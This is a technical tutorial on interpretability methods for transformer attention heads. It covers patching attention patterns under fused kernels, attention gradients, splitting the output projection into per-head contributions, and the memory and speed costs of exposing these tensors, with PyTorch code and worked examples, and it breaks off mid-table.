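In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one prompt, replaces an activation with its value from another prompt, and measures how the prediction changes. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* shows this for the residual stream. The same code works for attention patterns if the hook is on `hook_pattern`. Penzai, a JAX library, has a tutorial that patches the attention weights of Google's Gemma.

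Pasting in an attention pattern from another prompt makes a head attend to the same positions as it did in that prompt, while the values still come from the current prompt. This separates where the head attends from the content it moves. The two prompts need the same number of tokens, and corresponding words should be in the same positions.

This edit may seem to require eager attention, but the pattern depends only on the queries, the keys and the mask. A custom attention function can save the queries and keys from one run and give them to the fused kernel in another, together with the new values:

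```python
def sdpa_paste(module, query, key, value, attention_mask,
               store=None, saved=None, heads=None, **kwargs):
    layer = module.layer_idx
    if store is not None:
        store[layer] = (query, key)
    out, _ = sdpa_attention_forward(
        module, query, key, value, attention_mask, **kwargs)
    if saved is not None and layer in saved:
        q, k = saved[layer]
        other, _ = sdpa_attention_forward(
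            module, q, k, value, attention_mask, **kwargs)
        out[:, :, heads] = other[:, :, heads]
    return out, None
```

The function goes into the registry with `sdpa_mask`, like the one in the previous section. The first call passes an empty dictionary, kept in a variable, as `store` and fills it with queries and keys. The second call passes the entries for the layers of interest as `saved`. The code runs attention twice in those layers because replacing a shared key head directly would change the patterns of all four query heads that use it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the saved queries and keys take 5,120 numbers per token and layer, whereas the patterns would take 32 × n for a sequence of n tokens. At 8,192 tokens, the patterns would take 51 times as many numbers as the queries and keys.

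Attention weights that a researcher sets by hand aren't computed from queries and keys, so they need eager attention or a custom function that multiplies the new rows of weights by the values.

### What the backward pass returns

Let g be the gradient of some number, such as the difference between two logits, with respect to the head outputs z. Leaving out the sums over query heads that share a key head, the gradients for softmax attention are the standard ones, which *Rethinking Dense Linear Transformations* (2025) also lists:

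```
dV = Pᵀ g
dP = g Vᵀ
dS = P ∘ (dP − D)        D_i = Σ_j P_ij dP_ij
dQ = dS K / √128
dK = dSᵀ Q / √128
```

Here ∘ multiplies entry by entry, Q and K are the rotated queries and keys, and the last two lines divide by √128 because the scores are divided by it. A fused backward kernel discards dP and dS tile by tile, as it does P, and returns only dQ, dK and dV. It can compute D_i without a whole row because D_i equals the dot product of g_i and z_i.

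With eager attention, the gradient of the pattern takes one more line of code:

```python
out = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)
P = out.attentions[12]
metric = out.logits[0, -1, token_a] - out.logits[0, -1, token_b]
dP, = torch.autograd.grad(metric, P)
```

With a fused kernel, selected entries of the gradient with respect to the attention pattern are still easy to recover, because dP_ij is the dot product of g_i and v_j and doesn't involve the softmax. The g vectors come from the gradient at the input of `o_proj`, and the values come from `v_proj`.

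In the three-token example, taking the head output itself as the metric makes g equal to 1:

| Weight P | Value | dP | P × dP | dS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | −3.5 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 20 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 2.6 |

The first token contributes 5 to the output, but raising its score would lower the output by taking weight away from tokens with larger values. The gradients with respect to weights and scores therefore measure different effects and can have opposite signs.

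The main use for dP is attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. It estimates the effect of replacing an activation as the change in the activation times its gradient, so one backward pass covers every attention weight in every head. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) also applies gradients to the attention pattern on a single prompt, scoring each weight as P × dP. A commenter pointed out that setting a weight to zero changes the metric by −P × dP. The reply was that the sign is a convention, chosen so that a positive score marks an important weight.

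The approximation estimates the effect of zeroing without renormalisation. In the example, it correctly predicts that the output falls by 5, from 17 to 12, whereas masking the key raises the output by 7. A masking experiment is therefore a poor check on these scores. The estimate is less exact in a real model because later layers don't respond linearly to the change.

### Holding patterns fixed

Other attribution methods deliberately send no gradient through the attention pattern. An attribution graph, for example, shows how a model's features influence one another on one prompt. Kamath and colleagues explain that freezing the attention patterns makes these interactions linear, so the influence of one feature on another is well defined. In the formulas above, freezing keeps dV but sets dQ and dK to zero.

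*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for building such graphs in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The library applies stop-gradients to the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the outputs of earlier MLPs, so a single backward pass from a feature gives the exact direct effect of all earlier features on it. By default, the library builds on the older TransformerLens model class, which computes attention step by step and has a hook point on the pattern.

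The obvious way to freeze an attention pattern is to detach it, so that PyTorch treats it as a constant when computing gradients. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes doing this in the Pythia models by detaching the softmax probabilities just before the weighted sum of values. Detaching requires the pattern as a tensor, so this method can't be used with a fused kernel.

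Arora and colleagues instead stop the gradients on the query and key paths. This has the same effect, because a pattern computed from constant queries and keys is itself constant. They don't discuss fused kernels, but nothing in the approach needs the pattern as a tensor, so it should also work with SDPA:

```python
def sdpa_frozen(module, query, key, value, attention_mask, **kwargs):
    return sdpa_attention_forward(
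        module, query.detach(), key.detach(), value, attention_mask, **kwargs)
```

The forward pass is unchanged, and in the backward pass gradients flow only through the values. A method needs the detached pattern itself only if it also uses the attention weights elsewhere. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, computes its gradients from attention probabilities cached during the forward pass.

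Frozen patterns can work well for finding the neurons that matter. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a method that freezes attention, normalisation and part of the MLP nonlinearity in the backward pass. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the unfrozen model's preference for the right verb almost completely when tested in that model. The method needed one backward pass and outperformed a gradient method that used 10. Because it also freezes other components, the result doesn't isolate the effect of freezing attention.

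The drawback is that the graph can't explain why a head attended where it did. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the original attribution graph had a strong edge from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", which shows little more than that the model copied the name. The graph for a multiple-choice question likewise linked the letter B to the answer B without showing how the model identified B as correct. Kamath and colleagues developed their analysis of attention scores to fill this gap.

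Freezing can also mean keeping the original attention patterns while editing something else in the forward pass. Detaching the patterns doesn't do this, because an edit that changes the residual stream also changes the queries and keys in later layers, and therefore their patterns. The researcher has to paste in the patterns from the unedited run, which `sdpa_paste` can do with that run's queries and keys. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed to steer fewer than half as many heads for the same effect when they froze the patterns of the heads they weren't steering. They suspect that, without freezing, later heads compensate for the ones that stop attending.

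### Second derivatives

PyTorch's flash and memory-efficient backends support only first derivatives. If a user computes a gradient with `create_graph=True` and tries to differentiate it again, PyTorch raises an error because the derivative of the backward kernel is not implemented. Eager attention and SDPA's math backend don't have this limit, because they consist of ordinary operations that PyTorch can differentiate repeatedly.

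Researchers use second derivatives when they optimise a prompt to change an attribution score or study the curvature of the loss. Circuit tracing doesn't need them. It runs many backward passes through one forward pass, but each takes only a first derivative. Fused kernels allow the repeated passes as long as `retain_graph=True` keeps the saved tensors in memory.

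## Splitting the output projection to get each head's contribution

A fused kernel does not expose the attention pattern, but a hook on the input of `o_proj` can read the head outputs z under any backend. TransformerLens documents its `hook_z` as another name for the hook on that input.

Some research needs only z. For example, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) trains sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a sum of features, on the concatenated z vectors of all the heads in a layer. This lets the autoencoder find features spread across several heads.

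Each head's z vector is expressed in that head's own 128 coordinates, so a researcher can't directly compare it with another head's z vector or with a direction in the residual stream. These comparisons require the per-head result, which no backend stores. McCormick's *Patterns and Messages* derives it by splitting W_O into one matrix per head.

### Why the split is exact

Each number in the layer's output is a sum of 4,096 products, one for each column of the concatenated head outputs:

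```
out_c = Σ_k z_k W_O[k, c]        k = 0 … 4095
```

Every k belongs to exactly one head, so the sum can be grouped by head. If W_h stands for the 128 rows of W_O that belong to head h, then

```
[z_0 | z_1 | … | z_31] W_O  =  z_0 W_0 + z_1 W_1 + … + z_31 W_31
```

W_O is a stack of separate matrices, one per head, so each row of W_O multiplies only one head's output. In *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention*, McCormick describes the view of W_O as a projection shared by the heads as a common misunderstanding.

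A small example has two heads of width 2 and a model width of 3:

```
z_0 = (1,  2)     W_0 = | 1  0   2 |     z_0 W_0 = (1, 2,  0)
                        | 0  1  −1 |

z_1 = (3, −1)     W_1 = | 2  1   0 |     z_1 W_1 = (5, 3, −1)
                        | 1  0   1 |
```

The two per-head results sum to (6, 5, −1). The model would instead stack the two matrices and multiply once by (1, 2, 3, −1). The first number of its output is 1×1 + 2×0 + 3×2 + (−1)×1 = 6, where the first two products come from head 0 and the last two from head 1.

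### Which axis to slice

A head's slice is a set of rows of W_O in the formulas, but it may be a set of columns in memory, because PyTorch's `nn.Linear` stores its weight transposed, with the output axis first. GPT-2 in Transformers instead uses `Conv1D`, which stores the input axis first.

| Layer class | Stored shape | Slice for head h |
|---|---|---|
| `nn.Linear` (`o_proj` in Llama-3.1-8B) | output × input, 4,096 × 4,096 | `weight[:, 128*h : 128*(h+1)]` |
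| `Conv1D` (`c_proj` in GPT-2 small) | input × output, 768 × 768 | `weight[64*h : 64*(h+1), :]` |

For Llama, this code computes the per-head results of one layer:

```python
o_proj = model.model.layers[12].self_attn.o_proj
seen = {}
handle = o_proj.register_forward_hook(
    lambda module, args, output: seen.update(z=args[0], out=output))
model(**inputs)
handle.remove()

z = seen["z"].float().unflatten(-1, (32, 128))      # batch, n, 32, 128
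W = o_proj.weight.float().unflatten(1, (32, 128))   # 4096, 32, 128
result = torch.einsum("bnhd,mhd->bnhm", z, W)       # batch, n, 32, 4096
```

For GPT-2 small, the weight becomes `c_proj.weight.unflatten(0, (12, 64))` and the einsum string becomes `"bnhd,hdm->bnhm"`.

The usual mistake is to slice the weight along the wrong axis, often by copying code written for the queries. McCormick (2025), for example, gets one head's query weights in BERT by taking rows of an `nn.Linear` weight. That is correct for queries, because the heads lie along the output axis of the query projection, but in the output projection they lie along the input axis. Taking rows of Llama's `o_proj.weight` gives a 128 × 4,096 matrix, which multiplies z without an error and returns a tensor with the right shape but the wrong values.

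PyTorch raises no error here because the matrix is square. In DeepSeek-V3, 128 heads of width 128 make z 16,384 wide, while the model width is 7,168. The wrong slice gives a result 16,384 wide, so comparing it with the layer's output fails.

The per-head results should sum to the layer's output, apart from rounding:

```python
error = (result.sum(2) - seen["out"].float()).abs().max()
```

Checking that the terms add up catches a slice along the wrong axis but not a wrong head width, since splitting the 4,096 columns into 64 "heads" of 64 would also give the correct sum. The head width should come from the model's configuration or code. Dividing the model width by the number of heads works for Llama-3.1-8B, but for DeepSeek-V3 it would give 56 instead of 128.

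TransformerLens gives W_O an axis for heads, with shape (heads, head width, model width), so `W_O[5]` is head 5's slice whatever the original layout.

### Output biases and shared value heads

GPT-2's output projection has a bias, unlike Llama's. The model adds it once, after summing the heads, so it should be a separate term rather than part of any head's contribution. Dividing it equally among the heads would give the correct total, but nothing in the model corresponds to that division. A related mistake is to run the whole projection module on one head at a time, with the other heads set to zero. Each call adds the bias, so summing the results for GPT-2 small's 12 heads counts it 12 times.

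Each row of an ordinary attention pattern sums to 1, so a value bias b passes through the weighted average unchanged, and the head adds b W_h at every token, wherever it attends. One can leave this constant in the per-head result or move it into the output bias. The layer's output is the same either way, but the per-head results differ, so two tools can give different results for the same head and both be correct.

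The split works the same way with grouped-query attention, because query heads that share a value head still have separate slices of W_O. For example, heads 0 and 1 in Llama-3.1-8B share a value head. If both attend entirely to the same token, their z vectors are equal, but their contributions to the residual stream can still differ.

### When a norm follows attention

Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise the attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. With r_h for a head's result before the norm, the layer adds

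```
γ ∘ (r_0 + r_1 + …) / s        s = root mean square of the summed vector
```

where γ is a vector of learned weights. (The formula leaves out the small constant that prevents division by zero.) With s taken from the actual run, each head's share is γ ∘ r_h / s, and the shares add up exactly. But s depends on all the heads together, so one head's share changes when another head's output changes.

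In the two-head example, the sum (6, 5, −1) has a root mean square of 4.55. With γ equal to 1 everywhere, head 0 adds (0.22, 0.44, 0). Without head 1, the root mean square would be 1.29, and head 0 would add (0.77, 1.55, 0), about 3.5 times as much, although its own output is the same. Head 0's contribution after the norm therefore depends on the other heads, so any reported contribution should be labeled as measured before or after the norm.

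In Transformers, the Gemma norms store γ − 1, so the code has to add 1 to the stored weights. The norm used here is called `post_attention_layernorm`, but in Llama the module with that name normalises the input of the multi-layer perceptron and is not part of this calculation.

BERT normalises the residual stream itself after each attention layer and each perceptron, so every later norm rescales what an early head wrote.

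### Gates, adapters and quantised weights

Some models multiply the head outputs by a gate just before the output projection. Qwen3-Next, for example, multiplies each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1. In these models, the input of `o_proj` holds the gated outputs, which are the right ones to split. The attention function returns the ungated outputs, so the choice of z affects the earlier test of a recomputed attention row, which multiplies the row by the values and compares the result with z. If z comes from the input of `o_proj`, the test must also apply the gate before comparing.

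A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight. The sum is still a single linear map, so the split remains exact:

```
r_h = W[:, h] z_h + c · B (A[:, h] z_h)
```

Here c is the adapter's scaling factor, and [:, h] means head h's 128 columns. Only A needs slicing. It is simplest to merge the adapter into the weight before slicing. In PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, `o_proj.weight` on an unmerged model returns only the base weight, so code that slices it leaves out the adapter without warning. The summation check reveals the omission.

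McCormick proposes factoring the output projection in a similar way, into a separate narrow matrix for each head followed by one matrix that all heads share. Each head's contribution would then be z_h multiplied by that head's matrix and then by the shared one.

Quantised weights, which take 8 bits or fewer each, may not be sliceable at all. A common 4-bit format packs two weights into each byte of one long column, so the stored tensor has no head axis to cut along. One option is to convert the weight back to 16 bits and then slice it. Another is to let the module do the work:

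```python
def head_result(o_proj, z, h, width=128):
    only = torch.zeros_like(z)
    cols = slice(h * width, (h + 1) * width)
    only[..., cols] = z[..., cols]
    return o_proj(only) - o_proj(torch.zeros_like(z))
```

In this function, z is the flat input of `o_proj`. The subtraction removes the bias. The function handles adapters and either storage layout, though it runs a full projection for every head. Hooks on `o_proj` should be removed before calling the function, because they would also run on its calls to `o_proj`.

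When a scheme also quantises the activations, the separate results may add up only approximately. Some schemes choose the rounding step for each token from the largest number in its input. Zeroing the other heads can change that number, so the projection is not exactly linear.

### How TransformerLens exposes the per-head result

TransformerLens can do the split inside the forward pass. The option is called `use_attn_result`, and it is off by default because the results take so much memory. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), a test report that includes the source code, shows the steps in the older model class, HookedTransformer:

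1. multiply each head's z by its slice of W_O;
2. pass the tensor of per-head results through `hook_result`;
3. sum over the heads and add the output bias once.

The layer's output comes from the hooked tensor, so a hook can edit one head's contribution as well as read it.

In TransformerBridge, `hook_z` is the input to the output projection module, so its hooks normally run when that module is called. With `use_attn_result` on, the bridge does the multiplication itself instead of calling the module, so an edit registered on `hook_z` would be skipped without an error. To prevent this, the code that TransformerLens uses for models like GPT-2 runs the input hook explicitly before it splits the heads. An edit to z then carries through to the per-head results and, as with the option off, to the layer's output.

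By default, the TransformerLens bridge treats `hook_result` as an older name for the layer's summed output, with shape (batch, n, model width). Code written for HookedTransformer may expect an axis for heads, so it's worth checking that the tensor has four axes.

Anyone who only wants to read the results can leave the option off and compute them after the run. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) shows how `compute_head_results` does this by multiplying the cached z by W_O. The method also replaces any three-axis entries the bridge has left under the old name. It applies no norm after the projection, so for Gemma 2 it returns the results before the norm. `stack_head_results` collects the results of all layers and can add a "remainder" equal to the difference between their sum and the residual stream. For Gemma 2, that remainder would include the effect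 of the missing norm, so the total would still look right.

Both routes use more memory than necessary because they multiply element by element before summing over the head's coordinates. For heads of width 128, this briefly creates a tensor 128 times as large as the result. The einsum above avoids this. HookedTransformer's option also appears to be broken for 4-bit weights. The 4-bit branch multiplies by the whole of W_O, so `hook_result` receives output already summed over heads, and the next step tries to sum over a head axis that no longer exists. The report's tests did not cover this branch.

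### One number per head

Often the question is how far each head pushes the residual stream in one particular direction u. The direction might belong to a feature, or to the difference between two candidate answers. The full per-head result is then unnecessary, because the order of multiplication can change:

```
(z_h W_h) · u  =  z_h · (W_h u)
```

W_h u is a vector of 128 numbers that depends only on the weights, so one calculation serves every token and prompt. After that, each head needs one short dot product per token, and the output is a single number instead of 4,096:

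```python
a = (u.float() @ o_proj.weight.float()).view(32, 128)
push = torch.einsum("bnhd,hd->bnh", z, a)
```

With u = (1, 0, 1) in the small example, W_0 u is (3, −1) and W_1 u is (2, 2). Head 0 contributes 1×3 − 2×1 = 1 and head 1 contributes 3×2 − 1×2 = 4. Their sum is 5, which equals (6, 5, −1) · u. TransformerLens has an option to reorder the calculation this way for individual neurons, but `stack_head_results` has no equivalent for heads.

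Direct logit attribution is the most common use. The model normalises the final residual stream, then takes its dot product with a token's unembedding vector to get that token's logit. Using the unembedding vector as u therefore gives each head's direct contribution to the logit if the normalisation is ignored. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) leaves the normalisation out of its formula, as does *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), which applies the same projection to the output of a classifier.

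For Llama, including the norm takes two steps:

```python
U = model.lm_head.weight
u = (U[token_a] - U[token_b]) * model.model.norm.weight
```

The contributions at each token then have to be divided by the root mean square of that token's final residual stream, measured in the actual run. Omitting the division scales every head's contribution at that token by the same factor, which preserves their ranking but makes comparisons between prompts invalid. Omitting the learned weights changes the direction and can change the ranking. GPT-2's norm also subtracts the mean of the residual stream, and subtracting the mean of u from u has the same effect.

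Heads' contributions add up in the logits but not in the probabilities. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and two heads each raise the logit of the first token by 1. Either head alone would raise that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, an increase of 0.23. Together they raise it to 0.88, an increase of 0.38, which is less than the 0.46 obtained by adding the separate increases. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinated answers, faces this problem when dividing a change in probability among heads, so it does the division in the logits instead.

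### Removing a head

Removing a head from the computation doesn't require its per-head result either. If z_h is zero, so is z_h W_h, whatever the weights are. A hook can zero the head's columns on the way into the projection while the fused kernel stays in place:

```python
def drop_head(module, args, h=5):
    z = args[0].clone()
    z[..., 128 * h : 128 * (h + 1)] = 0
    return (z,)

handle = o_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(drop_head)
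```

In TransformerLens, the same method works by editing `hook_z`. In Gemma 2, the norm then runs on the reduced sum, so the other heads' contributions change too, as in the example above.

A head may add much the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may depend on that vector. Setting z_h to zero removes this constant part along with whatever the head contributed to this particular prompt. Replacing z_h with its average over many prompts keeps the constant part, so it is usually a better test of whether the head's response to the prompt matters.

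Removing a head may also change the logit by a different amount than the head's direct contribution. The direct contribution includes only what the head writes straight into the final residual stream. Removing the head also changes the input of every later layer, and those layers may amplify the effect or compensate for it.

Even with both measurements, a single head may be the wrong thing to study. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trains transformers on sequences generated by several independent factors, so the computation they have to learn is known in advance. The heads don't necessarily divide the factors among themselves, because the task fixes only their combined contribution. This is plausible because adding a vector to one head's result and subtracting the same vector from another's leaves the layer's output unchanged. A head's result that makes no sense alone may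 therefore make sense when added to the results of other heads.

### Splitting further by source token

A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so its contribution in direction u also splits by the token it came from:

```
z_h · (W_h u)  =  Σ_j P_ij · (v_j · W_h u)
```

This does need the attention weights P_ij, from eager attention or one of the recomputation methods. The factor in brackets doesn't depend on the query token. If `P` holds recomputed rows of shape (batch, 32, rows, n), and `v` is the output of `v_proj` for the same layer:

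```python
v = v.float().unflatten(-1, (8, 128))
vu = torch.einsum("bjgd,gqd->bgqj", v, a.view(8, 4, 128)).flatten(1, 2)
by_source = P * vu[:, :, None]        # batch, 32, rows, n
```

The `view` pairs each value head with its four query heads. Summing `by_source` over its last axis should reproduce `push` for the same rows. If the model has a gate, the gate has to multiply the values' coordinates first.

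In the small example, suppose head 0 attends equally to two tokens with values (0, 4) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 2). The tokens contribute 0.5 × (−4) = −2 and 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the head's total of 1 is the sum of two larger effects with opposite signs. The attention pattern doesn't show this difference because both tokens have the same weight.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use this split to find heads that retrieve information from a long text when the answer doesn't appear there word for word. They take the answer token's unembedding vector as u, add up each head's contributions from the relevant passage, then subtract its contributions from the rest of the text, rescaled to the same length. They test the resulting ranking of heads by disabling the top ones, replacing their query vectors with an average so that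 the heads still attend, but not in response to the question.

On Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads cut a score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method left it at 0.292. Much of that gap comes from the comparison between passage and background rather than from the output projection. When Gema and colleagues kept the comparison but scored heads by attention weight alone, the score fell to 0.148. Using the output projection identified heads whose removal did more damage in three of six models, made little difference in two, and did worse in Gemma-3-27B when they disabled 20 or 50 heads.

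To test whether removing any heads that push towards the answer would lower its logit, Gema and colleagues disabled heads that do so mainly from outside the passage. The score stayed near its baseline. The ranking of individual heads is less certain. On Qwen3-8B, only 2 of the top 10 heads were also in the top 10 by activation patching, which includes indirect effects. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the selected heads as a group and don't claim that each one matters on its own.

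Other questions concern whole spans of text instead of single tokens. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, for instance, adds up the contributions of two sources of input to compare their influence on the next token. For a few spans, a second call to the fused kernel can replace the pattern. With the same queries, keys and mask, but with the values outside the span set to zero, the kernel returns

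```
z_h(span) = Σ_{j in span} P_ij v_j
```

The softmax still runs over all the keys, so these are the model's own attention weights. Each span takes one extra attention call, which gives its contribution for every head and every query token at once. These contributions add up to the original z, and each one can be multiplied by the head's slice of W_O or dotted with W_h u.

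## What the exposed tensors cost in memory and time

The size of each tensor follows from its shape. For a batch of B prompts of N tokens each, and a model with H heads, one layer has:

```
attention pattern P     B · H · N²            entries
head outputs z          B · N · H · d_head    entries
per-head results        B · N · H · d_model   entries
```

Each entry takes two bytes in a 16-bit format and four in a 32-bit one. The attention scores have the same shape as the pattern.

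### Sizes for Llama-3.1-8B

For one prompt, at two bytes per entry:

| Tensor | 2,048 tokens, one layer | 8,192 tokens, one layer | 32,768 tokens, one layer | 8,192 tokens, all 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | 256 MiB | 4 GiB | 64 GiB | 128 GiB |
| Head outputs z | 16 MiB | 64 MiB | 256 MiB | 2 GiB |
| Per-head results | 512 MiB | 2 GiB | 8 GiB | 64 GiB |
| Log-sum-exp L (four bytes) | 256 KiB | 1 MiB | 4 MiB | 32 MiB |

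The model's weights take about 15 GiB. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, measured how much memory the rest of a forward pass needs in Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. With fused attention, memory use above the weights peaked at 104.5 KiB per token, or about 0.8 GiB at 8,192 tokens. One layer's attention pattern is therefore about five times as large as everything else the pass needs at once. (Logits can add to this. For Llama-3.1-8B they take another 2 GiB at 8,192 tokens, unless the call sets `logits_to_keep=1`.)

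The pattern grows with the square of the prompt length N, while the other tensors grow linearly. The pattern and the per-head results are the same size when N equals d_model. For this model that is 4,096 tokens, where each takes 1 GiB per layer. For shorter prompts, the per-head results are larger.

Most prompts in interpretability research are far shorter than that. At 64 tokens, the pattern takes 256 KiB per layer and the per-head results take 16 MiB. Across all layers, a batch of 64 such prompts takes 512 MiB for the patterns and 32 GiB for the per-head results. At 8,192 tokens, the temporary tensor described earlier for TransformerLens' `use_attn_result` option would take another 256 GiB for one layer.

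Splitting a text into shorter prompts reduces the memory the patterns take, but not the memory for the per-head results. The patterns for one prompt of 8,192 tokens take 4 GiB per layer, while those for four prompts of 2,048 tokens take 1 GiB in total. The per-head results take 2 GiB either way.

### Temporary, cached and saved for the backward pass

A run can need much more or much less memory than the table suggests, because three different things can hold a pattern in memory.

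The eager function itself needs temporary space for several copies. In Transformers, the softmax and the conversion back to 16 bits are one statement, so the scores stay in memory until both have finished. At 8,192 tokens, one layer briefly holds:

| Tensor | Size |
|---|---|
| Scores in 16 bits | 4 GiB |
| Softmax output in 32 bits | 8 GiB |
| Pattern converted back to 16 bits | 4 GiB |
| Total | 16 GiB |

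PyTorch may also copy BF16 scores to 32 bits before it takes the softmax, which would raise the peak to 20 GiB. If nobody keeps the pattern, PyTorch frees this memory after the layer and reuses it for the next one. A model can therefore run with eager attention on a GPU that can't hold the patterns from all its layers at once.

A cache keeps the 4 GiB pattern from every layer. With `output_attentions=True`, the last layer needs 16 GiB of temporary space while 31 earlier patterns are still in memory, for a total of 140 GiB. On an 80 GB GPU, the run would fail after about a dozen layers. TransformerLens' `run_with_cache` needs even more by default, 16 GiB per layer or 512 GiB in total, because it stores the scores as well as the patterns and the bridge loads models in 32 bits.

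Autograd, the part of PyTorch that computes gradients, saves tensors for the backward pass. For eager attention, it saves the 32-bit softmax output, which it needs for the gradient of the softmax, and the 16-bit pattern, which it needs for the gradient of the values. Together they take 12 GiB per layer and 384 GiB for the model. Collecting the patterns takes no additional memory, because autograd already holds the returned tensors. A fused kernel saves only the queries, keys, values, head outputs and L, which take about 161 MiB per layer.

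Autograd stays on when a model is loaded in evaluation mode, so each layer keeps 12 GiB. A researcher who only wants to read patterns can reduce this to 4 GiB by running the model inside `torch.no_grad()`.

To measure the peak of a particular run, one can use the same counters as Volodichev and colleagues:

```python
torch.cuda.reset_peak_memory_stats()
before = torch.cuda.memory_allocated()
with torch.no_grad():
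    out = model(**inputs)
extra = torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated() - before
```

The result leaves out the weights and inputs, which were already in memory. `nvidia-smi` shows a larger number because PyTorch keeps freed memory for later use.

### Generating one token at a time

During generation with a cache, each head's pattern is only one row per pass. At 8,192 tokens, the rows for all 32 heads take 512 KiB per layer, or 16 MiB for the model. Keeping the rows from every pass while the model generates another 1,000 tokens would take about 17 GiB.

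If a user asks `generate` for attention patterns, the first set takes the most memory, the full 128 GiB, because it covers the whole prompt. The `sdpa_with_rows` function can avoid this by running the prompt through the fused kernel and computing one row in each later pass.

Eager attention is still slower than a fused kernel during generation, mainly because it makes four copies of each shared key and value head. At 8,192 tokens, it reads 32 MiB of cached keys and values per layer, writes 128 MiB of copies and reads those back, so it moves 288 MiB where a fused kernel can move 32 MiB. Over 32 layers, that is 9 GiB per generated token instead of 1 GiB. With either method, the GPU also reads 15 GiB of weights per token.

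### How much slower eager attention is

Memory traffic gives a rough estimate of the extra time for a whole prompt. At 8,192 tokens, the eager function's reads and writes of scores and patterns total about 48 GiB per layer. An A100 with 2 TB per second of bandwidth would take about 0.8 seconds to move this data for 32 layers. Multiplying by the model's weights takes at least 0.4 seconds on the same GPU, and longer in practice, so eager attention might make the whole pass two to three times as long. At 2,048 tokens, the extra traffic would take only about half as long as the weight multiplications, because the traffic grows with N² and the multiplications grow with N.

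Volodichev and colleagues made the closest recent measurement, running Qwen3-8B on an H100 NVL. They wanted summary statistics of attention weights to detect answers that a given text doesn't support, and compared two ways of computing them for all 32 heads in all 36 layers. The dense method takes each layer's output from SDPA, then separately computes the weights for the answer's tokens, reduces them to statistics and frees their memory. The fused method computes the statistics with modified attention kernels.

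Their largest example had 785 answer tokens in an input of 7,200. The statistics added this much to a forward pass with SDPA:

| | Added time | Added peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 501 ms | 2.1 GiB |
| Fused | 53 ms | 23 MiB |

The dense figure covers only about a ninth of each pattern's rows and includes the time to compute the statistics, so it isn't a direct measurement of eager attention. It does support the point about temporary copies, because the measured peak was six times the roughly 345 MiB that the weights for one layer would take in 16 bits.

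On short inputs, with a median of about 500 tokens, the dense method took 1.19 milliseconds per layer and the fused method took 1.26. At that size, most of the time goes into launching GPU operations from Python, and the fused method also launches many of them. With eight inputs at once, the fused method was faster, at 4.71 milliseconds against 7.60.

*FlashBoB* (2026) compares PyTorch's unfused math backend with a new fused kernel that supports second derivatives, measuring whole training steps. On one B300 GPU, at the longest inputs both could handle, a complete second-order step was 1.56 to 3.78 times as fast with the fused kernel and used 53 to 89% less peak memory. The differences are probably smaller for someone who only reads attention patterns, because a second-order step differentiates through the backward pass and so uses attention more heavily than an ordinary forward pass.

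The best-known numbers are from 2022 and describe older hardware and software. Dao and colleagues found that FlashAttention used as little as one-twentieth of the memory of standard attention on an A100, and was up to 3 times as fast at common lengths of up to 2,048 tokens. Training GPT-2 medium took 6.9 days with FlashAttention, compared with 21.0 days with the Hugging Face implementation of the time. Training was 3.0 times as fast, while attention alone was 5.7 times as fast in a separate timing, because the rest of the model still takes time.

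### The cost of eager execution

Some of the largest slowdowns that papers report for interpretability tools have little to do with attention patterns. In the test by Blum and colleagues mentioned earlier, steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the time per generated token by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, but only 1.2% with ORIGAMI. The researchers sent 250 prompts at once to a server with two A100 GPUs and compared each tool with vLLM running without steering.

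Steering changes the residual stream and doesn't need an attention pattern. Blum and colleagues attribute the slowdown to eager execution. NNsight and TransformerLens run Python code during the forward pass, which rules out a CUDA graph, so the CPU must launch each operation individually.

Their tests of EasySteer, a steering tool built on vLLM, support this explanation. When EasySteer applied a simple steering vector inside the CUDA graph, its overhead was close to ORIGAMI's. In eager execution, it raised the time per token by 148 to 510% across four steering programs. Not all four programs matched the simple vector, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

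The TransformerLens figure is less certain. Blum and colleagues ran that test only once, and some of the 443% may come from eager attention because TransformerLens computes attention step by step.

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) uses SDPA throughout and changes only the execution mode. With one prompt at a time, generating a token took 17.07 milliseconds in eager execution and 11.96 with CUDA graphs, a speedup of 1.43×. These were single runs, and timings in eager execution varied a lot. Over ten runs, the speedup was 1.26×. The paper labels the slower setup "sdpa + eager", which is easy to misread as eager attention.

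These percentages don't apply to a researcher who adds a hook to an ordinary Transformers model, because that model already runs in eager execution and has no CUDA graph to lose. The comparison with vLLM matters for people who want to monitor or steer a model while it serves users.

### Saving memory, in order of usefulness

Suppose a researcher has a prompt of 8,192 tokens that contains 16 passages and ends with a 64-token answer. The question is how much attention each answer token pays to each passage, for every head in four layers. Collecting all the patterns would take 128 GiB, but the result needs less than a megabyte:

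| Step | Kept on the GPU | Temporary memory in one layer |
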